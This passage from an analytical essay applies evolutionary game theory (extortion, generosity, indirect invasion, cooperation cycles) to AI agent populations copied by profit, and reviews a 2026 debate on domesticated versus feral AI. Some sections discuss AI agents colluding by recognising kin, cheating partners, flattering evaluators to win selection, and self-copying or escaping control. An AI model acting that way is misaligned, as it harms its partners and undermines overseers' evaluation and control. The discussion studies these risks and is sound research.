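Multiplying by 26 gives 4v_CC + 13v_CD = 7v_DC. In each round, the extortioner's surplus minus three times the partner's is 2 − 6 = −4 if both cooperate, −1 − 12 = −13 if only the extortioner does, 4 + 3 = 7 if only the partner does, and 0 if both defect. The long-run average of this difference is −4v_CC − 13v_CD + 7v_DC, which is zero by the previous equation, so the extortioner's average surplus is exactly three times its partner's. The derivation doesn't depend on the partner's strategy, so no partner can change the ratio.

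Against an unconditional cooperator, this extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It earns about 3.73 per round, while its partner earns about 1.91. This is exploitation as defined earlier, since mutual cooperation would have given the partner 3. The partner still has no better reply, because it can raise its own score only by cooperating more, and the extortioner gains three points for each point the partner gains. As the extortion factor grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, but the partner's falls towards 1, where it has no reason to cooperate.

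Press and Dyson also simulated an extortioner with a factor of 5 against a partner that kept making small changes to its strategy to increase its own score. In every run the partner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. They call this partner an "evolutionary" player, although it changes through learning rather than selection. The result gives serious reason to worry that agents that learn from their own payoffs can be exploited, but it doesn't show that selection in a population favors extortion.

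A partner that understands it is being extorted can also defect until both sides earn 1, hoping the extortioner will offer better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. But defecting gains the partner nothing if the extortioner never changes its strategy.

### Winning matches and losing populations

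To see what selection does, we also need to know what extortioners earn from each other and from tit-for-tat. Two extortioners would each have to earn three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each gets 1. Tit-for-tat is formally an extortion strategy with a factor of 1, since it forces equal scores. If the scores are equal and one surplus is also three times the other, both surpluses are again zero. The average payoffs per round are then:

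| Own strategy | Against an extortioner | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 1 | 3.73 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1.91 | 3 | 3 |

The extortioner never scores less than its partner. But a lone extortioner among tit-for-tat players earns 1 while they earn 3 from each other, so selection removes it. A lone tit-for-tat player among extortioners only ties with them, but two tit-for-tat players can earn 3 from each other and start to spread.

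Even the victim can earn more than its exploiters. In a market of 99 extortioners and one unconditional cooperator, the cooperator loses every match but earns 1.91 from each. An extortioner earns 3.73 from the cooperator and 1 from each of the 98 other extortioners, for an average of about 1.03. The script copies agents with large balances, regardless of how many matches they won.

Extortioners still spread where everyone else cooperates unconditionally, until they make up 4/9 of the population. At that point both types earn about 2.52, less than the 3 that everyone would earn without extortion. The argument that repeated dealings hold exploiters in check therefore depends on some cooperators being willing to retaliate.

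*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) tested a related zero-determinant strategy that fixes its opponent's score at 2. The opponent was win-stay-lose-shift (also called Pavlov), which repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. The zero-determinant strategy won each match by about 2.45 to 2. But its players also held each other to 2, whereas Pavlov players earned 3 from each other. In the replicator equations, Pavlov drove the zero-determinant strategy to extinction from every starting point tested, including populations that were only 10% Pavlov. Simulations with 1,024 agents and a finite number of rounds gave similar results.

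In simulations with mutation, populations that began with only the zero-determinant strategy evolved into ordinary cooperators over about 500 generations. Without mutation, the zero-determinant strategy would have outcompeted those same cooperators. Most of its mutants lose the zero-determinant property, and the original generally does badly against those that defect. It can't establish itself because such mutants keep appearing. This might matter a lot for AI agents. If an extortionate prompt depends on exact probabilities, a language model that rewords it could easily produce copies that no longer extort and that displace the original, although a prompt that describes the general idea might survive.

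Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortioners can help cooperation evolve. If the only strategies are constant defection and win-stay-lose-shift, their simulated populations mostly defect, because win-stay-lose-shift cooperates with a defector every second round and gets nothing for it. Extortioners earn the same as defectors when the two meet, so they can replace defectors by chance. Win-stay-lose-shift then outcompetes the extortioners if the population is large enough. Tit-for-tat is slightly better than extortion at helping cooperation evolve in this way. In *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed players in networks where they interact only with their neighbours. They describe extortion in these networks as a "Trojan horse" that gets in among defectors and makes room for cooperators.

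### Generosity, partners and rivals

If extortion is a poor strategy in a large population, its opposite might be a good one. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous zero-determinant strategies, which take the larger share of losses instead of the larger share of gains. Either both players earn the full payoff for mutual cooperation, or both fall short of it and the partner's shortfall is a fixed fraction χ of the generous player's.

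In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation pays each player 2 per round. With χ = 0.6, a generous player cooperates with a constant defector in about 22% of rounds. The defector earns about 0.67 per round and the generous player loses about 0.22, so the defector wins the match. But a defector surrounded by generous players still earns only about 0.67 per round, while they earn 2 from each other.

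Stewart and Plotkin proved that such a strategy is robust in a population of N agents if and only if

χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1)

A strategy is robust if no mutant has more than a 1/N chance of taking over, the chance a mutant would have if it made no difference to anyone's payoff. For 100 agents, χ has to be at least 0.51, so a robust generous player can lose at most about twice as much as its partner when cooperation breaks down. The result holds even against mutants with longer memories. However, the proof assumes weak selection, in which payoffs have only a small effect on who gets copied, and selection by a script that deletes the five poorest agents every week may not be weak.

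Their simulations suggest that the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption. They started 1,000 populations of 100 players with extortion strategies and allowed mutations to other zero-determinant strategies. On average, the populations moved to generosity. When they allowed every strategy based only on the previous round, large populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have by chance.

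When Axelrod's tournament was re-run with zero-determinant strategies added, the extortionate ones won the most head-to-head matches, but a cooperative one had the highest total score, ahead of tit-for-tat, according to *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023). *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) likewise found that average payoffs in large populations approach the best the group could achieve. In its model, however, unconditional altruists can displace generous players and then allow selfish ones to return.

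More recent work divides most of the classic strategies into partners and rivals (Murase and Baek, 2020, *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*). A partner strategy earns the full payoff for mutual cooperation against a copy of itself and prevents any opponent from earning more than that. It may earn less than its opponent, but only when the opponent would have done at least as well by cooperating. Win-stay-lose-shift is a partner strategy if relationships are long and b is more than twice c. A rival strategy, such as constant defection or extortion, never earns less than its opponent.

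Generous tit-for-tat sometimes forgives a defection, cooperating with probability q after its partner defects. Against it, a constant defector gets qb per round in a long game, while a cooperator gets b − c. The defector therefore does worse as long as q is less than 1 − c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the strategy can forgive almost two defections out of three without making constant defection the better choice.

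The distinction between partners and rivals matters because large populations, long relationships and a high benefit from cooperation favor partners, while small populations and short relationships favor rivals. It also fits the definition of exploitation better than the contrast between selfish and altruistic agents, because a partner may be entirely self-interested as long as it makes cooperation the best reply.

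A strategy can sometimes be both a partner and a rival. Tit-for-tat is both in an endless game without mistakes, but a single mistake ruins it. Murase and Baek searched a large set of strategies exhaustively and found others that are both, including CAPRI ("cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and defect otherwise"), which performed very well in their simulations under a broad range of conditions. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* examines whether natural selection can produce such strategies unaided, and reports that dividing the population into groups helps. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, extend the theory of partners to players that react to an opponent's last several moves.

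### Where extortion still succeeds

Extortion can be an advantage when there are only a few agents. Suppose a single newcomer joins a population of extortioners, making M agents in total, and earns a surplus of s from each of them. Each extortioner earns χs from the newcomer (χ is now the extortion factor) and nothing from its other M − 2 partners. Its average surplus is χs/(M − 1), while the newcomer's is s, so the newcomer is ahead only if M is greater than 1 + χ. With a factor of 3, the threshold is four agents, as in the sabotage example and for a similar reason. The extortioners are ahead in a group of three, and the newcomer is ahead in a group of five.

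Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund confirmed the effect in simulations with all strategies that depend only on the previous round. Extortion was more common than chance would predict only in very small populations. An earlier version of their paper, *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), puts the limit at about 10 players for the payoffs they used. Stewart and Plotkin also found that defectors tend to dominate the smallest populations. A market of 100 agents is well above this limit. But if the operator split it into teams of three that traded only among themselves, and copied the richest agent in each team, extortion could become advantageous again.

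Extortioners can also escape their main weakness by recognizing each other. Adami and Hintze considered a version of the zero-determinant strategy that reads a tag on its partner, cooperates with its own kind and takes advantage of everyone else. This version takes over from constant defectors, which beat the original strategy, if it starts with more than 20% of the population. If its opponents also learn to cooperate with each other and defect against outsiders, it needs more than 69%. Adami and Hintze expect its advantage to be short-lived, since others can copy the tag or evolve ways to interfere with it.

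Strategies can evolve to recognize their own kind without tags. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) used evolutionary algorithms to train strategies to spread in simulated populations and to resist invasion. Some strategies developed handshakes, patterns of moves that identify a player's own kind, and the strategies best at resisting invasion used these handshakes. Agents that run on language models may recognize each other even more easily, since they can exchange messages and agents running the same prompt may phrase things alike. Such agents could be honest with each other and exploit everybody else, which is close to what Hendrycks fears for people.

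The last exception involves two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. An extortioner among the sellers deals only with buyers, so it never loses money to other extortioners, however common they become. Extortion can still die out after it succeeds, because once the buyers cooperate unconditionally, sellers do even better by defecting outright, and then the cooperative buyers disappear. Extortion lasts only if the sellers adapt too slowly to switch to defection.

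Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated repeated dealings between hosts and their symbionts. When both adapted at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts adapted faster, they gained at first, but in the long run the hosts evolved extortion and the symbionts cooperated. In an earlier version, the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus on average. Biologists call this the Red King effect, in which the side that evolves more slowly gets the larger share.

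AI markets could easily have this structure. A large platform might update its selling agents once a year, while thousands of customers adjust their buying agents every night to get slightly better deals. If the selling agents happen to play an extortion strategy, each adjustment that benefits a buyer benefits the platform several times as much, and the buyers' own adjustments lead them to accept the platform's terms.

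## The case that whoever controls copying decides the outcome

An operator can choose which agents get copied, though pessimists and optimists about exploitation mostly take as given the rule that agents that earn more leave more copies. Suppose the script in the market of 100 agents instead copied those whose trading partners earned the most, with the game and the agents unchanged. In the one-shot donation game, a cooperator's partner earns b more than a defector's partner, so the log-odds of cooperation would rise at the rate b instead of falling at the rate c. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 3 units of time. Under the original rule, defectors would take about 9 units to make the same gain.

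Boudry and Friederich defend a general version of this point in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). They argue that selection alone doesn't produce selfishness, and that the outcome of selection depends on who controls reproduction.

### Domesticated and feral populations

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control which of its members reproduce. It goes feral if it escapes that control. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer case, because breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, and owners often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, and selection has made them nearly the opposite of selfish.

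Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". His premises need only Lewontin's minimal conditions, but his conclusion relies on what blind selection does to wild animals. Hendrycks ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but say it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. Their claim about traits seems right to me only for dogs, whose breeders look at the trait they care about.

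A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. An operator who wanted exploiters could breed them. Boudry and Friederich claim only that selfishness won't emerge by default where people with foresight do the selecting.

Boudry and Friederich also treat how Darwinian a population is as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. His "Darwinian space" places populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately they copy, whether small changes make small differences to success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply without mutating. AI development is also far from the typical case, because companies borrow each other's ideas, which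 mixes the lines of descent, and engineers redesign systems in large leaps. Most importantly, intelligent agents direct both the variation and the selection, and Boudry and Friederich think the selection matters more.

The market of 100 agents is more Darwinian than the AI industry in most of these respects. Each new prompt has one parent and differs from it slightly, and an agent's balance depends largely on how it trades. Tangled descent also offers little reassurance, because a parasitic memory note can spread even if the agents carrying it aren't copied more than others.

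Competition between companies doesn't change Boudry and Friederich's conclusion. Airlines compete on safety, and flying has become much safer. Costly settlements contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed the airline's security failures. But this example depends on passengers who hear about disasters and can choose another airline, and cheated agents in the market have no such influence.

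### The exchange of 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring. Boudry quotes their objections at length and answers them in an essay, which he condensed into a commentary for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

One objection is that nobody controls copying centrally. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which versions spread. To Müller and colleagues, this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the dog breeds and medieval crops, and he argues that this variety makes it less likely that every lineage will end up selfish. But having many breeders adds variety only if they want different things, and thousands of operators who all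 keep the highest-earning agents would not diversify the result.

Müller and colleagues also argue that later users can undo early taming. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attack. Boudry accepts that this could cause harm but compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes, where the harm comes from people's intentions and not from blind evolution. His reply answers the charge that AI is evolving blindly, but not the question of whether exploiters will spread, because a chatbot that flatters customers into bad investments exploits them regardless of who selected it.

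The objection about intelligence is harder to dismiss. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect whether people can control the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports the trio's warning that this will make systems better at deceiving people and escaping. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a chess program has no conception of itself or of the people who run it, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with such a conception. Control over a narrow program is weak evidence that people can control agents that trade, plan and read their operator's emails.

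In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues add that people can test complex systems only by their behavior, so rare catastrophic failures may go unnoticed. If a prompt leads its agent to cheat in one delivery out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 deliveries will miss it about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it takes about 30,000. If 100 such agents each made 50 deliveries a week, there would be a case about every two weeks. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders selected on what they could see for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but *The Selfish Machine?* notes that crops such as potatoes often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

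The reply's appeal to precaution rests on the 1992 Rio Declaration, which calls for cost-effective measures against serious damage. Boudry objects that precaution leaves out the benefits people give up, as when countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots although COVID caused more of them. The declaration's condition that measures be cost-effective partly answers this objection. The objection applies better to the trio's stronger claim that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Precaution is a guide to acting under uncertainty, so it can't be used to determine whether a given population is domesticated.

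To show how near the danger is, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that evolution didn't produce this ability, but say it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry thinks feral AI will probably appear at some point, and expects an arms race with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about how close current techniques come to feral AI.

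### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides apply their views to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that rewrites and tests coding agents. Its benchmarks are SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. An agent's scores largely determine whether it becomes the parent of further versions. An agent that is better at coding may also be better at modifying its own code.

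Müller and colleagues stress this loop and the open-ended search, while Boudry stresses that people chose both benchmarks and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment. Both descriptions are accurate. The two sides disagree about how much control people keep if they decide what succeeds while the system produces the variants.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population in which people allocate computing power to programs and each program writes its own successors. Control over copying doesn't guarantee progress in this model. If every program writes a single successor that is worse than itself, people have nothing better to copy. But Harris proves that the population concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just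 like itself.

Harris's result supports Boudry's emphasis on selection, but selection maximizes what people reward, which may not be what they want. If fooling evaluators adds to fitness on top of real capability, selection favors both. A variant with 70 points of real quality and 10 points of flattery scores 80 and beats an honest variant that scores 75. *The Selfish Machine?* argues that it is circular to explain selfishness by supposing that AI systems hide selfish motives from their breeders. Harris's result weakens this reply because it requires no hidden motive, only some variants that impress evaluators more than they deserve.

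*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that generate and test several variants of themselves in each generation. More variants mean faster adaptation, but if the evaluation has the wrong target, they only speed up convergence on the wrong behavior, even as measured performance improves. Selection on real outcomes can correct the error, but perhaps slowly.

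This example therefore supports Boudry's side. But the Darwin Gödel Machine breeds agents by their test scores, so the quality of its results is limited by the quality of the test.

### An owner who sets only a profit rule

The market of 100 agents is a harder case because its operator never looks at how an agent earns its money. The operator can stop the script at any time, so the market is domesticated by the test of who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich also list profit incentives among the criteria that differ from those of blind selection.

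| Population | Source of variants | What success depends on | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breed | Mating and mutation | The breeder's preferences | The breeder |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model rewriting code | Benchmarks that people chose | The researchers |
| Market of 100 agents | A language model rewording prompts | Balances, which depend on the other agents | The operator |
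| Tierra, a world of self-copying programs | Random changes to code | Competition for memory and processing time | The researchers |

Boudry accepts Tierra as an example of ecosystem evolution, although it runs in a sandbox that its owners could switch off. An off switch therefore can't be enough to make a population domesticated. Tierra differs from a domesticated population because people don't impose the selection pressures and the programs copy themselves. People don't impose the selection pressures in the market either, but a script does the copying.

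For predicting whether exploiters will spread, the market should be grouped with the ecosystems, because the operator has chosen a number to maximize and left the population to work out what raises it. Pilgrim and colleagues found a mild version of the problem when penalizing agents for the length of their answers ruined the answers' accuracy. Basing reproduction on objective criteria instead of human judgment, as Harris suggests, wouldn't be enough here, because a cash balance is objective and still includes whatever an agent has taken from its partners.

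The market also meets a condition that Boudry sets for real deception. He argues that a moth's false eyespots deceive predators because the future of the moth's genes depends on the trick, whereas a deployed language model's propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. In the market, a prompt that passes off junk as good data leaves more copies if the trick works. The prompt's propagation therefore depends on deception in the same way as the gene's, even if the underlying language model's does not.

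The market is like the farms in that someone can fix the problem. Its operator can change the copying rule tomorrow, which nobody can do for a feral population.

### Measuring evolvability

Rana and Singh want regulators to be able to tell when a system needs such intervention. Their proposed risk assessment looks for five properties:

- agents can replicate or create new instances autonomously;
- prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to successors;
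- something varies them, such as rewriting, merging or fine-tuning;
- rewards, benchmarks, market performance or evasion create selection pressure;
- the agents can act on their surroundings through browsers, cloud services or other tools.

The market has at least the middle three, and arguably all five if an unattended script counts as autonomous. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has the middle three. Because the list treats benchmarks and market performance alike, it can be used to tell whether a system is able to evolve, but not whether people are steering it. It also gives no numerical cut-offs. The thresholds that Rana and Singh propose for release are mostly prohibitions and safeguards, including a ban on unsupervised self-deployment, agent variants that developers can revoke, and shutdown tests fixed in advance.

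Their example of why this is urgent is Continual Harness, which lets an agent refine its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. This is learning, and it becomes selection only if somebody copies some of the refined agents more than others.

The most useful proposal is that developers keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and reward models. An investigator could then count each agent's descendants, which is w in the Price equation. Audits of how the agents traded would supply z, the measure of exploitation, and together the records and audits would show whether exploitation and copying are correlated.

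### What would decide between the two sides

An experiment could test whether control of copying decides the outcome by keeping the copying rule fixed and changing only the starting mix of agents. The same traits should win each time if the people who set the rule decide the outcome, whereas the winners should vary with the starting mix if the population decides it. The simple models suggest that the starting mix matters when agents are copied according to profit. Constant defectors take over a population of unconditional cooperators, but nearly disappear when a fifth of the agents start out playing tit-for-tat. An agent's score on SWE-bench, by contrast, doesn't depend on which other agents are in the archive.

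Boudry would count evidence from language-model agents as genuinely Darwinian if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations, with deceptiveness both heritable and an advantage. If this happened when parents were chosen by profit alone, but not in control runs where they were chosen by lottery, profit could no longer be considered a reassuring criterion. If honest agents won from most starting mixes of the two types, the pessimists would have to explain why.

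The dispute over intelligence needs a different measurement. An operator could reward honest delivery, inspect some swaps openly and others secretly, and repeat the experiment with more capable models. If Müller and colleagues are right, the gap in honesty between openly and secretly inspected swaps will widen over the epochs, and faster in the more capable populations. If Boudry is right, the gap should stay small, and changing the rule in epoch 500 should work as quickly as changing it in epoch 50.

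## The case that neither cooperation nor exploitation lasts

On the fourth view, no strategy wins permanently, so it doesn't make sense to compare the winners from different starting mixes. In the earlier example, tit-for-tat players reduced constant defectors to less than 1% of the population by generation 30, but the example ended there and left out mutation. Defection could have come back if the example had continued and copying had occasionally produced a new defector.

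Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and that this casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about reciprocity. A pure strategy specifies a move, without randomness, for every possible history of play. When two copies of a pure strategy meet, only one history occurs, so the instructions for all other histories go unused. A mutant that differs only in those unused instructions behaves just like the residents and earns the same score. To be evolutionarily stable, the resident strategy would then have to score higher against the mutant than the mutant scores against itself, but those scores are also equal.

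Selection doesn't remove unconditional cooperators from a tit-for-tat population, because neither strategy defects first, so tit-for-tat never retaliates and both earn the same payoff. Constant defection is stable in the one-shot game but not in the repeated game. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner, so among constant defectors it always defects and earns the same payoff as they do.

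### How a harmless mutant lets in a harmful one

A mutant that acts just as the residents do earns the same payoff and does no damage by itself. But it can open the way for what García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call an indirect invasion. The mutant first becomes common by chance, a process called neutral drift. A different mutant, which the residents alone would have kept out, then spreads by selection because it does well against the first.

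Take the ten-round donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, after the defectors have gone. Everyone cooperates in every round and earns 20 per match, so selection has nothing to act on. A new defector would earn 30 from each unconditional cooperator and 3 from each tit-for-tat player. If a is the share of unconditional cooperators, the defector does better than the residents when

30a + 3(1 − a) > 20

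This requires a to be above 17/27, or about 63%. The earlier example ended with 24% unconditional cooperators, so a defector appearing then would fail. It would succeed if drift first raised the share of unconditional cooperators above 63%.

If 100 agents all earn the same and the market deletes and copies them at random each week, unconditional cooperators that start at 24% of the population have about a 38% chance of reaching 63% before they die out. Either outcome takes about 600 weeks on average. The operator's run of 500 epochs could easily end before then, with perfect deliveries throughout and a population that a single bad copy could cause to collapse.

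An operator would get no warning from the delivery records, because agents that would retaliate against cheating and agents that never would both deliver good data as long as nobody cheats. The operator could check how many would retaliate by sending in a test agent that delivers junk and counting how many partners stop cooperating with it.

A population of constant defectors can return to cooperation in a similar way. Suspicious tit-for-tat players drift in, and García and van Veelen show that they make it possible for a third strategy to spread, one that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. In the ten-round game, this strategy loses 2 against each constant defector but earns 17 against each suspicious player, which cooperates with it from the second round on. The existing players earn nothing from one another, so the cooperative strategy can spread once suspicious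 players make up about 11% of the population.

With these payoffs, populations leave defection more easily than cooperation. Under neutral drift, a single mutant in a population of 100 has about a 9% chance of growing to 11 agents, but less than a 2% chance of growing to 63. The comparison depends on which mutants appear. *In and out of equilibrium* (2010) likewise concludes that populations will on average be reasonably cooperative, although paths out of equilibrium lead towards both more and less cooperation.

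### Cycles in simulated populations

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied finite populations whose members could play constant defection, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. The populations cycled from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. Classical theory would favor constant defection, because it was the only strategy that did strictly better against itself than any alternative did against it. Yet the populations could spend nearly all their time at tit-for-tat.

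This result is less general than it looks. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, point out that the model reduced tit-for-tat's payoff to account for its complexity, so unconditional cooperators could replace it without relying on chance. They also object that two of the three strategies are cooperative, which favors cooperation from the start. In their example without this penalty, with 20 agents and a mutation rate of 1 in 1,000, the population still spent much of its time in fully cooperative mixtures of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation. Cooperation fell modestly when they included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move.

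Van Veelen and García (2012) found that with complexity costs, constant defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. But if the costs are small enough, almost neutral mutants can still lead a population out of full defection. Such costs might well apply to AI agents, since a prompt with rules for retaliation is longer and costs more to run.

Adding more strategies doesn't remove the instability. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that if relationships are likely enough to continue, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game has a way out through a neutral mutant. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategy alone. To test whether evolving populations find these exits, they simulated agents whose strategies were machines with any number of internal states. A mutation could add or delete a state, change the move made in it, or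 change which state came next.

The 2018 paper shows runs with 512 and 1,024 agents, payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and an average of four rounds per match. The mutation rate was 1 in 10,000, so a new mutant appeared in the smaller population about once every 20 generations. Both populations moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the transitions out of equilibrium in populations of more than 500 agents, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. García and van Veelen conclude that smarter strategies wouldn't stop the cycles, because the proof covers strategies of any complexity.

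Cycles of cooperation and defection can also occur when players know which round is last. In theory, rational players should defect in that round, therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the start. But *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) found lasting cycles in which cooperators returned after periods of defection. With a simple set of strategies, the cycles disappeared when mutation became rare enough, but they could continue even at low mutation rates when a larger set allowed different responses to unexpected moves.

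### What changes the time spent cooperating

Mistakes weaken tit-for-tat. In a long donation game, two tit-for-tat players who retaliate over an accident earn only half of what they would from steady cooperation. Unconditional cooperators don't retaliate, so they have an advantage over tit-for-tat and can replace it without drift. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports that in a population of 100, a single tit-for-tat player has a 1.3% chance of taking over from constant defectors, slightly better than the 1% expected by chance, but that unconditional cooperators can then easily invade.

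However, mistakes can also make a strategy stable. If every history sometimes occurs by accident, every instruction in a strategy is sometimes used, so mutants can no longer differ from it without affecting their payoffs. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Changing the rules of the game can have a similar effect. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026), a deviation sends the pair back to the start, and some equilibria become strictly stable, although constant defection seems to be among them.

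Win-stay-lose-shift benefits most from mistakes. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns more and keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators earn less and can't spread by random drift. In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) calculated how a population of 10,000 would divide its time among strategies if mistakes occurred and mutations were extremely rare. The table gives their results for c = 1, first with unconditional cooperation, constant defection, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, and then with a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten.

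| Benefit b | Constant defection, four strategies | Win-stay-lose-shift, four strategies | Constant defection, with generous tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift, with generous tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97% | 1% | 36% | 63% | 0.4% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 6% | 30% | 67% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 97% | 3% | 2% | 94% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At b = 1.5, adding one strategy that forgives a tenth of defections cuts the time spent in defection from 97% to 36%. If the added strategy forgives a third of defections instead, the time spent in defection is 95%. A third is the limit, 1 − c/b, at which a constant defector does as well as a cooperator.

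At b = 3, the population almost never leaves win-stay-lose-shift. This is a serious problem for the claim that nothing lasts, because AI agents make mistakes, whereas García and van Veelen's simulated machines carried out every move correctly. Imhof and colleagues considered only a few strategies, so their result doesn't prove that cooperation would last in an open-ended population. But cycles seem far from inevitable when mistakes are common and the benefit of cooperation is more than twice its cost.

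The outcome can also depend on the strength of selection. If win-stay-lose-shift competes only with constant defection, the benefit must be about 3 times the cost under weak selection and 3.6 times under strong selection. When tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation are also present, the benefit need only be twice the cost at any strength of selection, because tit-for-tat first displaces the defectors.

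García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found a stronger effect among the eight deterministic strategies that respond to a partner's last move. When any strategy could mutate into any other, tit-for-tat was the most common across a wide range of selection strengths, and constant defection overtook it only under very strong selection. When each mutation could change only one of a strategy's three instructions (what to do first, after cooperation and after defection), constant defection overtook tit-for-tat under much weaker selection. When a language model slightly rewords a prompt, the change is probably more like a one-instruction mutation, and the script may select strongly. Both conditions would favour defection in the market.

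The mutation rate matters even more. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) simulated 100 agents who could always defect, always cooperate or play a slightly generous tit-for-tat. The benefit of cooperation was only about 1.4 times its cost. With mutation rates below about 0.4%, almost all agents defected almost all the time. Between about 2.5% and 6%, agents cooperated about 90% of the time. When they chose strategies at random, they cooperated about 57% of the time.

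Frequent mutation helps cooperation in two ways. It keeps adding generous tit-for-tat players to a population of defectors, until there are enough of them to benefit from each other. It also keeps a few defectors in a cooperative population, which stops unconditional cooperators from spreading by drift, because in the ten-round game an unconditional cooperator loses 10 points to a constant defector while a tit-for-tat player loses only 1. An operator who immediately removed every defector might therefore make the population easier to exploit later.

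These figures suggest that models with very rare mutation are a poor guide to AI populations. The market copies five prompts a week, so at a mutation rate of 2.5% to 6%, rewording changes an agent's strategy about once every three to eight weeks. At García and van Veelen's rate of 1 in 10,000, it would do so once every 2,000 weeks. A language model that rewords every copy will surely change strategies more often than that, though not necessarily in the unbiased way that Tkadlec and colleagues assumed.

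### When agents change the payoffs

All of these models keep the payoffs fixed. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let benefits and costs evolve along with strategies. Their populations of 100 started with B = 3 and C = 1, under strong selection. Mutations could raise or lower both values, but only together, along the line

B = 1.25C + 1.75

Cooperation spread quickly while the payoffs were fixed. Once the payoffs could change, selection favored larger benefits and costs, because cooperators gain more when the benefit exceeds the cost by a wider margin. Defection then took over, even though the payoff from mutual cooperation kept rising. In many cases the population's average payoff fell.

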